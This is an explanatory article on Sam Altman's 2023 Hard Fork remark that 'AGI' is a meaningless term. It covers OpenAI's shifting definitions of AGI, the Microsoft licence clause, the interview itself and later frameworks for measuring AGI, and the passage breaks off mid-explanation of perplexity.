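# Sam Altman's 2023 remark that AGI is a "ridiculous and meaningless term"

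## What did "AGI" mean, and what depended on it, in November 2023?

On 15 November 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, called AGI "a ridiculous and meaningless term" and apologised for continuing to use it. He was speaking on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork to its hosts, Times technology columnist Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, founder of the technology newsletter Platformer.

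AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Loosely, it means AI with broad abilities at or above human level, and people inside and outside the field had long complained that nobody could define it more precisely. The complaint was odd coming from Altman, because OpenAI said it existed to bring about AGI safely, and the terms of its contract with Microsoft, its largest investor, depended on whether a given system counted as AGI.

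### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, for systems that would rival the human brain and could replace human intelligence in industry or war, but few people noticed. The term caught on after the researcher Shane Legg suggested it in the early 2000s to Ben Goertzel, who wanted a title for a book of essays. Goertzel published the book as *Artificial General Intelligence* in 2007. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory.

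Legg and Goertzel wanted a name that would distinguish their aim from most of the field's work at the time. A chess program of that period could beat the world champion but do nothing else. Researchers call such a system narrow. "General" referred to their ambition to build a machine that could handle different kinds of problems, as people do. The word specifies how broad the machine's abilities must be, but not how good it must be at each task or compared with whom. Anyone who wanted to base a decision on the term had to define that standard themselves.

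### The Charter's definition

The OpenAI Charter, a short statement of principles from April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the sentence unchanged since at least March 2019, and it was still on OpenAI's website in January 2023. Each of the definition's three parts leaves something to settle.

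An autonomous system carries out a job with little supervision, planning the steps, detecting when one fails and trying another. A program that answers one question at a time, while a person picks the questions and checks the answers, is not autonomous in this sense, however good its answers are. People used ChatGPT in roughly this way in 2023. But OpenAI did not specify how much autonomy "highly" required, so it is hard to say whether a system that needed a manager's approval once a day would qualify.

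"Outperform humans" makes results the test. The machine doesn't have to be conscious, understand what it is doing, or work the way a brain does. OpenAI did not specify which humans it has to outperform. A system might do better than the median accountant but worse than the best one, or better than any single engineer but worse than a team of ten. OpenAI also did not specify how to measure performance. Software that does a job slightly worse than a person, at a hundredth of the price, outperforms the person on cost but not on quality.

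The last part, "most economically valuable work", sets how broad the system's abilities must be. It has to be better than people at the things they get paid for, but it doesn't have to be able to raise a child or be good company. "Most" presumably means more than half, but the definition doesn't specify how to measure work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that desk work makes up 40% of all hours worked and 60% of all wages. A system that outperformed people at every desk job but could do no physical work would pass if one counted wages and fail if one counted hours. The work that counts as most valuable also changes over time. When machines take over a task and its price collapses, that task makes up little of the total value of work, and the work that stays expensive is the work machines do badly.

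None of this was urgent in 2023, because the gaps in the definition would start to matter only as systems came close to meeting it. *‘Magic Intelligence in the Sky’*, a Gizmodo article written just before OpenAI's board fired Altman, said that ChatGPT did not begin to approach a tool better than humans at most tasks. It would have been hard to read the Charter in a way that counted GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, as AGI.

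### Looser wordings

OpenAI did not keep to the Charter's wording when it addressed the public. In February 2023, Altman opened the OpenAI post *Planning for AGI and beyond* by restating the company's mission and defining AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This definition omits autonomy and work and compares only intelligence. "Generally" could mean either "across the board" or "for the most part".

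A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. A machine that answered any scientific question better than any scientist, but acted only when asked, would be smarter than humans in a plain sense but not highly autonomous. A large fleet of dependable, unimaginative software agents could do most office and factory jobs more cheaply and with fewer mistakes than people. Those agents might meet the Charter's test, but nobody would call them smarter than humans in general.

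*OpenAI's technology explained* (OpenAI, 2023), published five weeks before the Hard Fork interview, used a third wording, describing AGI as "AI that's at least as smart as a person". This definition includes AI that only matches a person, whereas the Charter and Altman's post both require AGI to surpass humans.

The differences could be stylistic, since a company has to explain itself to several audiences and "economically valuable work" is not a phrase for the general reader. Altman's February post presents a more substantial difficulty. He wrote that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", and that progress would likely continue past it. (Researchers at Google DeepMind built a graded scale on a similar idea that November.) If ability rises smoothly, where to draw the line for AGI is partly a matter of choice. Yet in the same post Altman treated closeness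 to that line as a guide for how to act. He wrote that OpenAI was becoming more cautious about releasing models as its systems got "closer to AGI", and he wanted public standards for when "an AGI effort" should stop a training run.

### What the word decided

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission, in the words of OpenAI's *Our structure*, is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". A nonprofit's mission has more legal weight than an ordinary company's mission statement, because the directors owe their duty to the mission. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, said that each director had to act to further the mission, which he summed up as "safe AGI that is broadly beneficial", and that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was humanity, not OpenAI's investors. The directors therefore needed some idea of what AGI was to know exactly what they had a duty to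 bring about.

OpenAI had to raise outside money without giving up that duty. Training large models takes enormous computing power, and in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, to raise the billions of dollars it expected to need. Investors and employees in this "capped-profit" company, as OpenAI called it, could earn a return up to a limit, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit also kept control of the company. Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the nonprofit could override any for-profit interest and even cancel the company's obligations to its shareholders if safety required it.

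Another promise in the Charter depends on what "AGI" means. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety, so it committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. To keep the promise, OpenAI would have to estimate a rival's chance of reaching AGI up to two years in advance, and two honest forecasters with different ideas of AGI could give very different estimates for the same rival.

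In 2023, the page about OpenAI's structure on its website said that the nonprofit's board "determines when we've attained AGI." CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* reproduces the passage, which repeats the Charter's definition but changes "systems" to "a highly autonomous system". The change may just be loose drafting, but on a strict reading, a hundred specialised programs could qualify together under the Charter's wording and not under the structure page's. OpenAI published no test or procedure to go with the definition, so the board could decide as it saw fit.

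According to Gizmodo, the board had six members in mid-November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. So when Altman told Roose and Newton that the term was meaningless, he was one of the six people responsible for deciding when it applied. Two days later, on 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that he would leave as chief executive and director, and described the nonprofit, whose board had removed him, as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities".

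### The licence to Microsoft

The board's verdict would have affected Microsoft most immediately. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in 2019 and signed an agreement the next year for exclusive rights to OpenAI's models, according to Fortune's (2024) account of a later lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its founders. Microsoft invested more in 2021 and in January 2023, and the newsletter enlightenedspectator puts the total at $13 billion or more. In return, Microsoft got a licence to use OpenAI's technology and sell products built on it.

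The licence had a limit from the beginning. When OpenAI announced the partnership in July 2019, it wrote that it meant to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Willison identifies this phrase as the first public trace of what became known as the AGI clause. By 2023 the structure page was more explicit. Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI's board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (2023) quotes it as saying that a system the board judged to be AGI was "excluded from IP [intellectual property] licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", and that those terms covered only "pre-AGI technology". Altman had similarly told the senators that Microsoft had no seat on the board and that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern".

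Accounts differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. Fortune reported that Microsoft's licence would expire once OpenAI achieved AGI, and Willison also says its commercial rights would become void. OpenAI's narrower wording in 2023 excluded "such a system", which suggests that Microsoft would have kept its rights to GPT-4 and other earlier models but not had rights to the new one. The narrower reading is probably the better guide to OpenAI's public position, though the practical difference might not have been large, since customers would soon have wanted the newer system.

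The nonprofit could have done more or less as it liked with that system. The technology writer M.G. Siegler mentions that the board might have released the technology as open-source software or shut it off entirely.

All this gave the two companies opposite interests in how AGI was defined. Fortune (2024) wrote that everything would change to OpenAI's advantage once it reached AGI, though this slightly oversimplifies the situation in 2023, when OpenAI still relied on Microsoft. Altman had told the senators that Microsoft's investment provided "necessary capital and advanced supercomputing infrastructure", and a board that declared AGI early would have endangered the partnership that paid for the next model. Still, billions of dollars of Microsoft's money depended on how six board members, none of whom it had appointed, would interpret the words "most economically valuable work".

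That was how it looked from outside. The contracts were confidential, and information disclosed since shows that the public definition only partly described what the companies had agreed by November 2023. The 36-page agreement of 2019 became public in 2026 as an exhibit at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a news item on the exhibits, reports that the two companies had adopted the Charter's definition, in the singular form that OpenAI later used on its structure page. At that stage the contract matched the public statements.

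By the time of the interview, OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly agreed on a financial test for AGI. The Information reported the 2023 agreement in December 2024, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to a summary of the report that Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Willison takes this to mean that AGI had become a matter of profit. But "only when" supports a weaker reading, that OpenAI had to meet the profit test and that meeting it might not have been enough. This fits The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, in which the systems must also outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

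A profit test appeals to investors because accountants have familiar ways to check or dispute a sum of money, and nobody has an equivalent way to check whether a system is "highly autonomous". It also protected Microsoft, because OpenAI could not take a system out of the licence until that system was capable of earning the early investors the maximum the cap allowed. But it is a strange measure of intelligence, since two systems with identical abilities could fall on different sides of the line if one of them faced cheaper competitors. It also pushed back the date when a system would count as AGI by a long way, because OpenAI was losing money and, as The Decoder notes, did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

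When Altman spoke with Roose and Newton, OpenAI had one definition of AGI in its Charter, two looser ones in its public writing and, if The Information's report is right, a stricter one in a contract that the public had not seen. Altman had also used the term himself only days before. In a Financial Times interview that Gizmodo quotes, he described AGI as a distant goal that OpenAI was working toward, with "a lot of compute to build out between here and AGI".

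## What did Altman say about AGI in the interview?

In Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, Newton recalled running into Altman a few days before OpenAI's developer conference in early November 2023, when Altman suggested that they talk about AI's long-term future. Altman recorded the interview with the two hosts at the New York Times's San Francisco bureau on the morning of Wednesday 15 November. He appeared at the APEC CEO Summit, a meeting of business leaders from around the Pacific, on Thursday (Mollman, *What Sam Altman said about AI at a CEO summit*, 2023), and OpenAI's board fired him on Friday.

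The hosts released the interview during the crisis that followed it. On Monday 20 November, Newton announced that they had just posted it with a transcript. One podcast directory dates the episode, The New York Times' *Mayhem at OpenAI + Our Interview With Sam Altman* (2023), to that day and another to the 21st, probably because of time zones. Roose wrote in his introduction to the edited transcript, The New York Times' *I Think We're Heading Toward the Best World Ever*, that Altman now planned to run a laboratory at Microsoft. This was out of date by late Tuesday 21 November, when OpenAI announced Altman's return. On Friday 24 November, The New York Times' daily news podcast, The Daily, replayed the conversation as *'Hard Fork': An Interview With Sam Altman* (2023).

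Nothing in the interview connects Altman's remark about AGI with his firing from OpenAI. The Daily's producers said they were running the interview to shed light on why he had become controversial inside the company. Roose wrote that nobody in the room, including Altman, had any idea what was coming. The board said it removed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

### The remark and the apology

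In the audio, Altman brought up AGI before either host did, while explaining that OpenAI had released ChatGPT early to give people and institutions time to adapt. He contrasted this with a plan he said others in the field had favoured, in which a small group would build "the AGI" in secret and then switch it on all at once. He thought that would be very bad. The Times cut the passage, so in the edited transcript Roose is the first to mention AGI.

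Roose then said he wanted to discuss the path to AGI later, but to define it first. In the audio, he also asked where the field stood "on the continuum". Altman replied that he thought AGI was "a ridiculous and meaningless term", and added, "So I apologize that I keep using it." The apology makes more sense in the audio than in the edited transcript, because he had used the term only moments earlier, though he presumably also meant its use in years of talks and company documents. An automatic transcript of The Daily's repeat garbles the end of the apology but otherwise matches what the Times printed.

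He did keep using it. In the edited transcript alone, Altman says "AGI" six more times after apologising for it.

Roose said he never knew what people meant when they talked about AGI. Altman, who had called the term meaningless a few seconds earlier, answered, "They mean really smart A.I." So he did think people had a rough meaning in mind. He was probably objecting that the term doesn't specify how smart the AI has to be, or at what, but he didn't say this and the hosts didn't press him.

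Roose, not Altman, made the best-known argument for Altman's view, saying that a hundred AI researchers would probably give a hundred different definitions of AGI. The line is easy to misattribute to Altman because it supports what he had just said and the automatic transcript runs the speakers together without names. Altman offered no argument of his own at that point for calling the term "meaningless".

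Altman had taken a different position eight months earlier, on Lex Fridman Podcast's *Sam Altman* (2023), which came out on 25 March. He told Fridman, a computer scientist who hosts long interviews, that the field was entering a phase "where specific definitions of AGI really matter", according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. The alternative, he said, was to give up on definitions and say "I know it when I see it". GPT-4 didn't feel close to AGI to him even by that standard. He said he would think a science-fiction novel was a bad book if its AGI were GPT-4. Both approaches assume that the term refers to something. On Hard Fork, he didn't say whether he had changed his mind, or why.

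### ChatGPT's level

Roose next tried to get an answer by using a definition from Google DeepMind researchers. He described their Levels of AGI scale, published that month, and said they put ChatGPT and its rivals at Level 1, roughly equal to an unskilled human or slightly better. In the edited transcript, he simply asks whether Altman agrees. In the audio, he first made a concession by asking how close we were, supposing that AGI did mean something and was defined this way.

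Altman didn't take up the offer. He said that what mattered was "the curve and the rate of progress", and that there would never be a milestone everyone agreed to call AGI. These are separate claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that the technology's ability rises along a curve, as he had already written in February. The second is a forecast that people won't agree on a point along that curve. But people often do agree on such points. Children grow up gradually, and most countries still agree on a birthday at which they become adults. In any case, OpenAI needed only a decision by its board, not everyone's agreement.

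He went on to say that most of the world only cared whether the systems were useful. In the audio, he also made a small dig at the scale Roose had just described, saying that there would be researchers who "write papers like that" and that academics would debate them. The Times kept the part about usefulness in its edited transcript but cut the researchers and academics, so readers still see Altman being dismissive of the scale but miss that he was also dismissive of the people who make such scales.

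Altman was indifferent to the rating. He didn't know whether to say Level 1 or Level 2, and ended with "call it a Level 1. Doesn't bother me at all." He was declining to argue about it, so it would be a stretch to report that he endorsed DeepMind's scale or called ChatGPT a low grade of AGI.

In another passage missing from the edited transcript, one of the hosts, apparently Roose, objected that the rating slightly undersold ChatGPT, because it was better than skilled people at some things and worse than anybody at many others. Altman's next answer supports the objection. He said that GPT-4 was bad at reasoning, which a lot of valuable human work requires, yet "vastly superhuman" in its knowledge of the world, and that it sometimes made things up in a way no person would. In the audio, he added that this was very different from how we think about evaluating human intelligence.

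That last remark, which the Times also cut, is the closest Altman came to giving a reason to distrust a single grade. We expect a person who knows an enormous amount about a subject to reason about it at least passably, so we can learn a good deal about them from one grade. GPT-4's reasoning didn't match its knowledge, so an average of the two wouldn't accurately describe either. But Altman didn't apply this point to AGI, and he moved on to what the product was good for.

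### Years and thresholds

Altman gave no date for AGI in the edited transcript. The years he did mention, which are easy to take out of context, referred to AI's reliability. Roose had said that companies were holding back from AI because it could give wrong answers, which a novelist might tolerate but a hospital or law firm could not, and asked whether it would ever be reliable enough for them. Altman expected a big step forward over the coming years, and then a time, "I don't know if it's like 2026, 2028, 2030, whatever", when people would no longer talk about the problem. A system could be reliable enough for a law firm and still fall well short of any of OpenAI's definitions of AGI, just as a pocket calculator is very reliable without being generally intelligent.

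Roose mentioned the only timescale that came up alongside AGI. Late in the interview, he said he wanted to go beyond "the five-year horizon we've been talking about" and asked what a good world after AGI would look like. This might suggest that Roose thought AGI was more than five years away. Altman answered the question but did not address the timing.

Altman used the phrase "capability thresholds" when Newton asked about regulation, not as part of the argument about AGI. President Biden's recent executive order required developers to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Altman said that no company, large or small, was training at that scale yet. A technology executive had told Newton that such rules only protected the companies already ahead. Altman disagreed and thought the reporting burden was light, but he wished the reporting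 requirement depended on "evals and capability thresholds", meaning tests of what a model can do.

The difference matters because computing power is only a proxy for capability. If engineers find a more efficient way to train, a model can become more capable without using more computing power, and so without crossing a threshold based on the number of operations. Altman was proposing a better trigger for reporting requirements. He didn't say AGI should be one of the thresholds, and a regulator could test whether a model helps people carry out cyberattacks, for instance, without having a view on what AGI is.

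Altman himself brought up AGI again a moment later. Roose mentioned Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who Roose thought had taught Altman at Stanford. Ng had suggested that talk of human extinction was a way to get governments to hold back smaller competitors. Altman said he didn't expect extinction. He then recalled that Ng had once called it "totally irresponsible" to talk about AGI because it would never happen, and guessed that Ng might now say something different. This was an odd point to make about a term he had just called meaningless, because the claim that AGI will never happen can be wrong only if "AGI" refers to something that could happen.

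### The novel-physics question

Roose returned to the subject, acknowledging that AGI was not Altman's favourite term but saying that people in the industry used it as a milestone. He asked what stood in the way of AGI, which he defined as "a computer that can do any cognitive task that a human can." Altman asked in reply whether Roose would call it AGI if OpenAI built an AI that was really good but couldn't discover novel physics.

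Roose said he would probably still call a system AGI if it couldn't discover new physics. On a strict reading of his own definition he shouldn't have, since discovering new physics is a cognitive task that some humans can do. He must have had an ordinary person in mind, and Altman's example showed that this is a different standard. The Charter's phrase "outperform humans" also leaves unclear which humans it means.

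When Roose asked him the same question on Hard Fork, Altman didn't say yes or no. He repeated that he disliked the term and said, "I wouldn't call that done with the mission." This was his version of the scientific-discovery test on the show. It is a test of whether OpenAI must keep working, not a definition of AGI, and passing it wouldn't necessarily mean the work was finished. The test also still relies partly on the term, because OpenAI's mission is about AGI.

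Newton asked whether the vision was a machine that did original science better than people. Altman said he believed that all lasting human progress came from science and technology. He said that if a system enabled people to do things they couldn't do unaided, "just even as a tool", he would count it as a massive triumph and happily retire. This is a looser requirement than discovering physics, and it leaves out the autonomy required by the Charter. A telescope already lets astronomers find things they couldn't find without it, so Altman presumably meant a much larger contribution, though he didn't say how large.

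Altman then moved further from the Charter, saying that before reaching that point, OpenAI might make something that created "incredible economic value" but was "not the kind of AGI superintelligence that we should aspire to". Such a system could pass the Charter's test, yet Altman was in effect saying that it would disappoint him. He also combined two terms that usually mean different things. Superintelligence means AI well beyond the best humans, while most definitions of AGI require much less.

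Before the Hard Fork interview, Altman had been fairly consistent in wanting a machine that could make scientific discoveries, but much less consistent about whether to call it AGI or superintelligence. In March he told Fridman that a system unable to "significantly add to the sum total of scientific knowledge" was not, for him, a superintelligence. At a talk in Cambridge on 1 November, two weeks before the Hard Fork recording, students asked him whether larger language models would lead to AGI. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman on AGI*, he said that another breakthrough was probably needed for something he saw as critical to "a general intelligence", then said he would use the word superintelligence instead. Hermiston Herald's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says that ChatGPT is not the way* (2023) quotes what he said next: "If superintelligence can't discover novel physics, I don't think it's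 a superintelligence."

On Hard Fork, Casey Newton asked what stood between current models and new physics. Altman said the models had to get better at reasoning, and retold an example about Isaac Newton from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. At one stage of his life, the right thing for Isaac Newton to do was to read every mathematics textbook he could find, talk to professors and work through problem sets. Altman thought OpenAI's models were doing more or less this. But Isaac Newton couldn't have learned calculus from books that didn't contain it. He had to come up with new ideas and test them, which the models couldn't do yet.

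"I think you need that before we want to call it AGI," Altman concluded. He had earlier refused to say whether a machine that couldn't discover physics would be AGI, but here he set a demanding condition for using the term. Hardly anyone has invented anything comparable to calculus, and we don't normally conclude that everyone else lacks general intelligence. Perhaps he meant only the ability to have and test new ideas, which is far more common, and used Newton as a vivid example.

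### Life after AGI

Newton later said that he and Roose felt a kind of dizziness when they thought about the future of AI, and that he had had a nightmare about AGI that year. Altman said he had also had extreme moments of this vertigo, particularly around the launch of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, but that "you do get your legs under you". He expected the future to be less different than people think, saying "we invent AGI, and it matters less than we think." In the edited transcript he continues, "And yet it's what I expect to happen." Nothing before this explains the "and yet", so the Times probably cut a sentence in which he admitted how strange his prediction sounded.

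When Roose asked why, Altman said that there was a lot of inertia in society and that humans were "remarkably adaptable to any amount of change". These reasons imply different amounts of change. Inertia would keep daily life much as it is, because firms, schools and governments are slow to take up new machines, whereas adaptable people could see their lives change a great deal and stop finding it remarkable. Researchers could check for inertia by measuring how quickly businesses adopt AI, but adaptation would be hard to detect from outside, since people who had adapted would report that not much had happened.

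Altman said that a world with AGI would still have governments and squabbles, and that people would stay busy, in jobs that might look even sillier to us than podcasting would have looked to people several centuries ago. He also described material abundance beyond what we can probably imagine, and computers that could do "unbelievably different" things for their owners. Near the end of the interview, he called the technology the most important and beneficial that humanity had yet invented, and said that it could be "quite disastrous" if people weren't careful.

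## Does the lack of an agreed definition make the term meaningless?

In Altman's exchange with Roose, the argument for calling AGI a meaningless term was that people who work on AI define it differently and that there will never be a moment when they all agree it has arrived. Both observations are well supported, but many useful words also have competing definitions and no agreed point at which they begin to apply.

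Roose's line about a hundred researchers and a hundred definitions closely follows the paper he then brought up. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues wrote in *Levels of AGI* (2023) that 100 AI experts would probably give "100 related but different definitions". Roose left out the important word "related". The Google DeepMind researchers reviewed nine well-known definitions, including the Charter's, and found that all emphasised generality to some degree. Much of the disagreement was about how well the machine had to perform, at which tasks, and compared with whom.

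Altman repeated his forecast in 2024. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes him as saying that he and his interviewer would probably not agree on the month or even the year in which AGI arrived. The Turing test is a good precedent, because people never agreed on when a machine first passed it but could still tell before from after. A machine passes if people who exchange written messages with it can't tell it from a human. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the popular version of the test "went whooshing by" while daily life carried on, but also that "all of a sudden we were on the other side".

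AGI has clear cases even without an agreed definition, just as some men are plainly bald or plainly not, though nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. A pocket calculator isn't AGI, while a machine that did every job better and more cheaply than the best person, with no supervision, would meet Roose's definition and all of OpenAI's public ones.

The harder problem is that people use the term for different properties. In the September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser points out that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who cares mostly about generality, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system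 shouldn't need to consume the entire internet to learn. More facts about GPT-4 wouldn't settle this dispute. But a word with several meanings isn't meaningless, and speakers can fix the problem by saying which meaning they intend.

Disagreement over the definition does the most harm when a decision depends on it. Economists can argue indefinitely about what poverty is, but a government that pays benefits to the poor has to set an income threshold. OpenAI and Microsoft were in a similar position, since a licence worth billions of dollars depended on what counted as AGI. Altman had good reason to call "AGI" a bad term for a contract, or for a board's duties, unless somebody first wrote down a test, but his claim that the term is meaningless went further.

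### A machine that can't discover physics

Altman's question to Roose shows how far the definitions diverge. A machine that can do any cognitive task an ordinary person can, but can't discover new physics, would count as AGI under some definitions and not others.

Roose defined AGI as a computer that can do any cognitive task "that a human can". Under that definition, the verdict is yes if "a human" means an ordinary person, as his answer to Altman implied.

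The machine's inability to discover physics hardly matters under the Charter's definition, because discovering physics is a tiny part of paid work. On the description alone, though, the machine probably doesn't qualify. It only matches an ordinary person, while the Charter requires it to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. People with years of training do much of that work, and an ordinary person can't read a brain scan or draft a merger agreement. The answer could change if the machine could learn a profession in an afternoon, or if low cost counted as outperforming. It also depends on how much supervision the machine needs and whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues suspected that it didn't, because OpenAI had shut down its robotics research in 2021.

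The machine doesn't complete OpenAI's mission under Altman's discovery test, and his later comment about Isaac Newton suggests that he wouldn't have called it AGI. Applying the test to less clear-cut cases requires knowing what counts as a discovery. A new law of nature surely would, but a more accurate value for a known constant might not. It also requires knowing whether the machine must make the discovery itself, since Altman said he would be happy with a tool that let people make it.

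So the same machine is AGI under one definition, probably not under another, and not under a third, although everyone agrees on what it can do. Each verdict is still informative to a listener who knows the definition behind it. "AGI in Roose's sense" means a machine that can handle ordinary mental work, and "AGI in Altman's sense" means one that can produce new science.

### Attempts to fix the meaning

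Morris and colleagues dealt with the disagreement by replacing a single cutoff for AGI with a grid. One axis is performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, meaning whether it does one clearly defined set of tasks or a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
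|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online services that farm out tasks to people |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
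| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

"Skilled" means that a system is compared only with people who have the relevant skill, so its written English is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system's level depends on its performance on most tasks, not its best ones. The researchers placed ChatGPT at Level 1 because they judged it Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. The scale therefore already allows for the host's view that Level 1 undersold ChatGPT, since a system can perform above its overall level on some tasks.

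The grid places rival definitions on one scale, though it doesn't specify where AGI begins. Morris and colleagues put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Emerging, the Charter's at Virtuoso, and many of the others at Competent. The machine that can't discover physics would fall around Levels 1 and 2, because an ordinary person is about average at what most adults practise and unskilled at nearly everything else.

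The percentiles are less exact than they look, because Morris and colleagues left open which tasks belong on the list and what share of them a system must pass. They thought the share would be "a very high percentage" but probably not all, and they proposed no benchmark. Other researchers drew up different scales. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) has three levels, and its Level 3 is a system far beyond human capacity that improves itself without human help, while Level 3 on DeepMind's scale is a system roughly as capable as a good professional.

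Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) proposed a more specific definition in *A Definition of AGI*: AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of data on human mental tests and which divides intelligence into broad abilities. They chose ten of these abilities, weighted each at 10%, and specified tasks for each, so that a score of 100% means AGI.

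| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
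| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The zeros for memory storage mean that neither model could keep learning from experience the way a new employee does in the first week. The GPT-4 column also supports Altman's description of that model in the interview as strong on knowledge and bad at reasoning.

The total depends heavily on the weights. If knowledge, literacy and mathematics made up half the score instead of 30%, GPT-5 would get about 68% with the same abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable and that the total can mislead. A system could score 90% and still have no long-term memory, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. Because they leave grading to human judgement, two careful graders could give the same model different scores.

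Still, the paper is evidence that experts can agree on some of what AGI means. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now warns about its dangers, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of companies' claims about language models. They also distinguish AGI from superintelligence and from profitability, noting that the iPhone makes billions without being generally intelligent.

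Google DeepMind returned to the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which proposes comparing AI systems with a broad sample of adults on ten mental faculties and reporting a profile for each system instead of one score. It describes the framework as a starting point.

### Who gains from a vague word?

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that the vagueness is useful to the people selling AI. They call AGI "a vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and a way for technology executives to avoid accountability while they collect private and public money. They think the definitions mostly suit the finances of whoever offers them, and they call the reported $100 billion profit test much better defined than the Charter's wording.

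Hanna and Bender argue that "AGI" suggests something of enormous power without committing anyone to a claim that could fail. Their criticism differs from Altman's, because a word with no meaning would be no use for raising money. OpenAI's record partly fits their argument, since the company gave the public loose definitions and its investors a number. But the term was already vague before it attracted money. Gubrud and Legg came up with it when few people would fund such work, and several of the people who have tried hardest to make it precise work for Google, which sells AI. A company can also avoid accountability by giving up the word, because nobody can accuse it of missing or secretly crossing a line that its chief executive says doesn't exist.

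Hanna and Bender also object that talk of AGI makes people believe a program good at predicting words could do important work, such as "doing science autonomously". Events since then have weakened that objection, at least for mathematics.

### Newton's textbooks in 2026

Altman said on Hard Fork that Isaac Newton couldn't have found calculus in textbooks that didn't contain it, and that the models of 2023 could do little more than study the textbooks. In 2026, AI systems solved major open problems in mathematics. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that OpenAI said one of its models had begun to produce "groundbreaking results in mathematics".

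An open problem has no known solution, so these systems have done something that Altman said their predecessors couldn't. His example was also mathematical, which makes the results more relevant to his test than the phrase "novel physics" would suggest. But proving a known conjecture is different from inventing calculus, because somebody else has already stated the question and decided that it matters, whereas Newton had to work out which concepts he needed.

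Physical theories, unlike mathematical proofs, have to be tested against observations. A proof is correct if each step follows from the ones before, and a computer can check this in the time it takes to run a program. A physical theory can be consistent and still be false, and testing it may require a telescope or particle accelerator that takes years to build. Success in mathematics therefore makes it more likely that AI can come up with good physical theories, but it doesn't show that AI can tell which of them are true.

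Ben Goertzel told Musser that OpenAI's Astra model lacked a creative spark and only did faster what he could already do himself. His judgement is about his own work with one model, and it would be hard to extend to proofs that had eluded mathematicians. Burnell and colleagues give a reason why such arguments drag on. People usually call a result creative if it is new and good, but "good" is subjective in most fields. Famous open problems are an exception, because mathematicians agreed they were important before anyone had solved them.

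All this is evidence that the term is not meaningless. In 2023 Altman said what he wanted to see before using the word AGI, and three years later we can tell which parts have happened.

### Following the curve instead

In the interview, Altman suggested watching "the curve and the rate of progress" instead. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a way to do this. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

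Perplexity measures how badly text surprises a model. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. Researchers take the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the piece that actually came next, average these over the passage and reverse the sign:

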